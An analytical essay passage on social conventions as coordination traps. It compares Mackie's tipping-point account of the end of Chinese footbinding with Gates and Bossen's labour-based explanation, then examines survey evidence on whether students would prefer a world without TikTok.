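Chinese families who bound their daughters' feet began when the girls were about six to eight, bending the smaller toes under the foot and bandaging it tightly. Footbinding was extremely painful and left women crippled, and perhaps a tenth of the girls died from it. Mackie argues that parents continued because men expected a respectable bride to have bound feet. A family that stopped alone would have spared its daughter the pain but ruined her chance of marriage. Even families who opposed footbinding therefore practised it, and a ban by China's Manchu rulers in 1665 failed.

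In 1874, missionaries founded a society whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Larger societies followed in the 1890s, and one eventually had 300,000 members. The promise about sons was essential because it gave members' daughters possible husbands. Like the cohesive groups in network models, families who married among themselves could keep a custom that the rest of the population rejected.

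Mackie explains the change with two thresholds: the share of families that could stop together without being worse off, and the larger share at which everyone else would want to follow. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that when everyone binds, binding is worth 0 to a family and natural feet are worth −2. Each additional tenth of families that stops raises the value of natural feet by 0.5 and that of binding by 0.1. If 40 percent of families stop together, they are no worse off than before, but the others will follow only when 50 percent have stopped. If a campaign then persuades people that binding is worth 0.5 less and natural feet 0.5 more, the tipping point falls to 25 percent, and the others will follow the 40 percent who have already stopped.

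Footbinding ended quickly once it began to decline. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area, the share of girls whose feet were bound fell from 99 percent in 1889 to 94 percent in 1899 and to zero by 1919. Mackie takes this as evidence of a tipping point because he thinks modernisation was too gradual to explain it.

The anthropologist Hill Gates objected that the village women she surveyed almost never recalled any campaign against footbinding. She and Laurel Bossen offered a different explanation in *Bound Feet, Young Hands*, based on interviews with 1,800 elderly women. In their account, binding kept young girls sitting still to spin and weave, and families depended on selling what they made. When factory goods made this work unprofitable, parents no longer had a reason to bind their daughters' feet.

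Regional differences give this explanation some support. *The Shaping of a Gender Norm* (2023) compares counties by how well their land suited rice, which required more field labour from women than wheat did. A one-standard-deviation increase in how well the land suited rice relative to wheat was associated with a footbinding rate 5.7 percentage points lower. Quartz's *Chinese footbinding was about work, not sex* reports that the economists Xinyu Fan and Lingwei Wu also found more footbinding where the land suited cotton. In Harvard Gazette's *Unraveling a brutal custom* (2011), Bossen says that girls in Yunnan who did handwork for income had 4.5 to 1 odds of being bound, or a chance of about 82 percent. That figure is weak evidence without the rate among girls who did no such work.

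Mackie replied that Gates's findings complement his own. He pointed out that families openly weighed a daughter's marriage prospects against the work she could do, and that the societies may have influenced villagers indirectly through the elite. The two explanations can work together. If factories made bound feet less useful, they also lowered the share of families that had to stop before the rest would follow. A rapid decline would then fit either account. To tell them apart, researchers would need to compare villages with similar work for girls, only some of which had pledge societies nearby.

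The dispute also bears on whether footbinding was a worse equilibrium for everyone. On Mackie's account, parents and daughters would both have gained if all families had stopped. If Bossen and Gates are right, parents gained from their daughters' work while the girls bore the pain. Footbinding may then have been terrible for the girls without being a coordination failure among the parents who chose it.

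Mackie also applied his theory to female genital mutilation. In a 1980 survey of Somali students, 60 percent of the 70 women wanted to abolish the practice, but 66 percent planned it for their own daughters. He calls this pattern "a sure sign" of an inferior convention. The survey is suggestive, but its percentages imply only that at least 26 percent of the women both wanted to abolish the practice and planned to continue it.

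### Would students rather live without TikTok?

Surveys can measure more directly how people value an equilibrium they are not in. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, did this for TikTok and Instagram in experiments with college students that used real incentives. Economists usually value such a service by the payment a user would need to give it up. But if everyone else keeps using the service, that payment includes compensation for being left out. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore measured separately the payment students would need to quit alone and the value they placed on a world in which others quit too.

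Donaldson (2026), in *How do social media platforms trap users in networks*, reports that students asked for $59 to give up TikTok on their own, yet were willing to pay $28 for a shutdown that applied to everybody. If we set the value of the present situation at zero, quitting alone is worth −$59 and a shutdown for everyone is worth $28, which fills three of the four cells in a payoff table.

| | Everyone else uses TikTok | Nobody else uses TikTok |
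|---|---|---|
| Student uses TikTok | $0 | Not determined by the two prices |
| Student does not | −$59 | $28 |

A student who has quit is $87 better off if everyone else has quit too. Addiction alone can't explain this difference, because a student who only wanted help to stop would get the same help from quitting alone. Bursztyn and colleagues found that both platforms made students better off by the standard measure, but that the result was negative once they included the harm to people who don't use the platforms.

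The evidence of a worse outcome is stronger here than for QWERTY, but it doesn't yet show that students are in a coordination game. That depends on the missing cell, which is how much a student would enjoy TikTok after everyone around them had left. If they would still enjoy it, they would go back, and so would the others. The situation would then be a prisoner's dilemma, and only a ban or some other lasting restriction would keep people off. It seems quite possible that students would go back if only those at one university left, since they could still watch videos by strangers, but they couldn't go back if the whole platform closed.

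Suppose instead that having an account nobody else used would be a slight nuisance, $5 worse than having none. Everyone staying off TikTok would then be an equilibrium. But if payoffs change in proportion to the number of people who quit, a student would benefit from quitting only if at least 92 percent of the others did. Using TikTok would remain risk-dominant unless the nuisance exceeded $59. Announcing that most students would like to leave might therefore change very little.

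The figures also describe students as a group. Some may value TikTok highly even if the typical student would prefer it gone, so the study does not establish that nearly everyone would gain from losing it. Students also had to put a price on a situation they may never have experienced. They might find other ways to keep in touch, or miss the app more than they expected.

Donaldson also reports on research at UNSW in Sydney which suggests that a platform can keep its users without addicting them, as long as leaving is worse than staying. A company could do this by improving the service or by making life harder for people without it. If it made quitting alone $10 more painful, for instance, students would ask for $69 to quit alone, and TikTok would look more valuable even though nobody enjoyed it more. Bursztyn and colleagues see a similar problem with luxury brands, which people may buy partly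 because not owning them signals low status.

### Payoffs that nobody has observed

When everyone follows a convention, nobody receives the payoffs of the alternative, so researchers have to estimate them. They can look at another population that already uses the alternative, as Swedish officials did with traffic in Denmark. But the two populations may differ in other ways, and the payoff may depend on what neighbouring populations do. For example, driving on the left works well on an island, where drivers don't cross a land border into a country that drives on the right.

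Researchers can also test the alternative on a small group. This works for a keyboard layout, because a typist's speed depends little on which layout other people use. It works badly when the benefit depends on everyone taking part. A trial in which ten students give up TikTok would measure the harm of being left out, and might make a change that everyone wanted look like a mistake.

If the whole population switches, researchers can observe both equilibria, but at different times. Prices, technology and laws may have changed in between, and some of those changes may have caused the switch. People also adapt, so their approval afterwards does not reliably measure what they would have gained or lost beforehand.

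Sweden shows that millions of people can change a convention on a fixed date, and Tinghsien shows that a nearly universal custom can disappear within a few decades. But case histories like these can't show how often populations remain stuck with an inferior convention, because historians tend to write about conventions that changed dramatically or that someone thinks should have changed. David acknowledged this limit in 1985, when he called his keyboard story illustrative and left open how much of the world works the same way.
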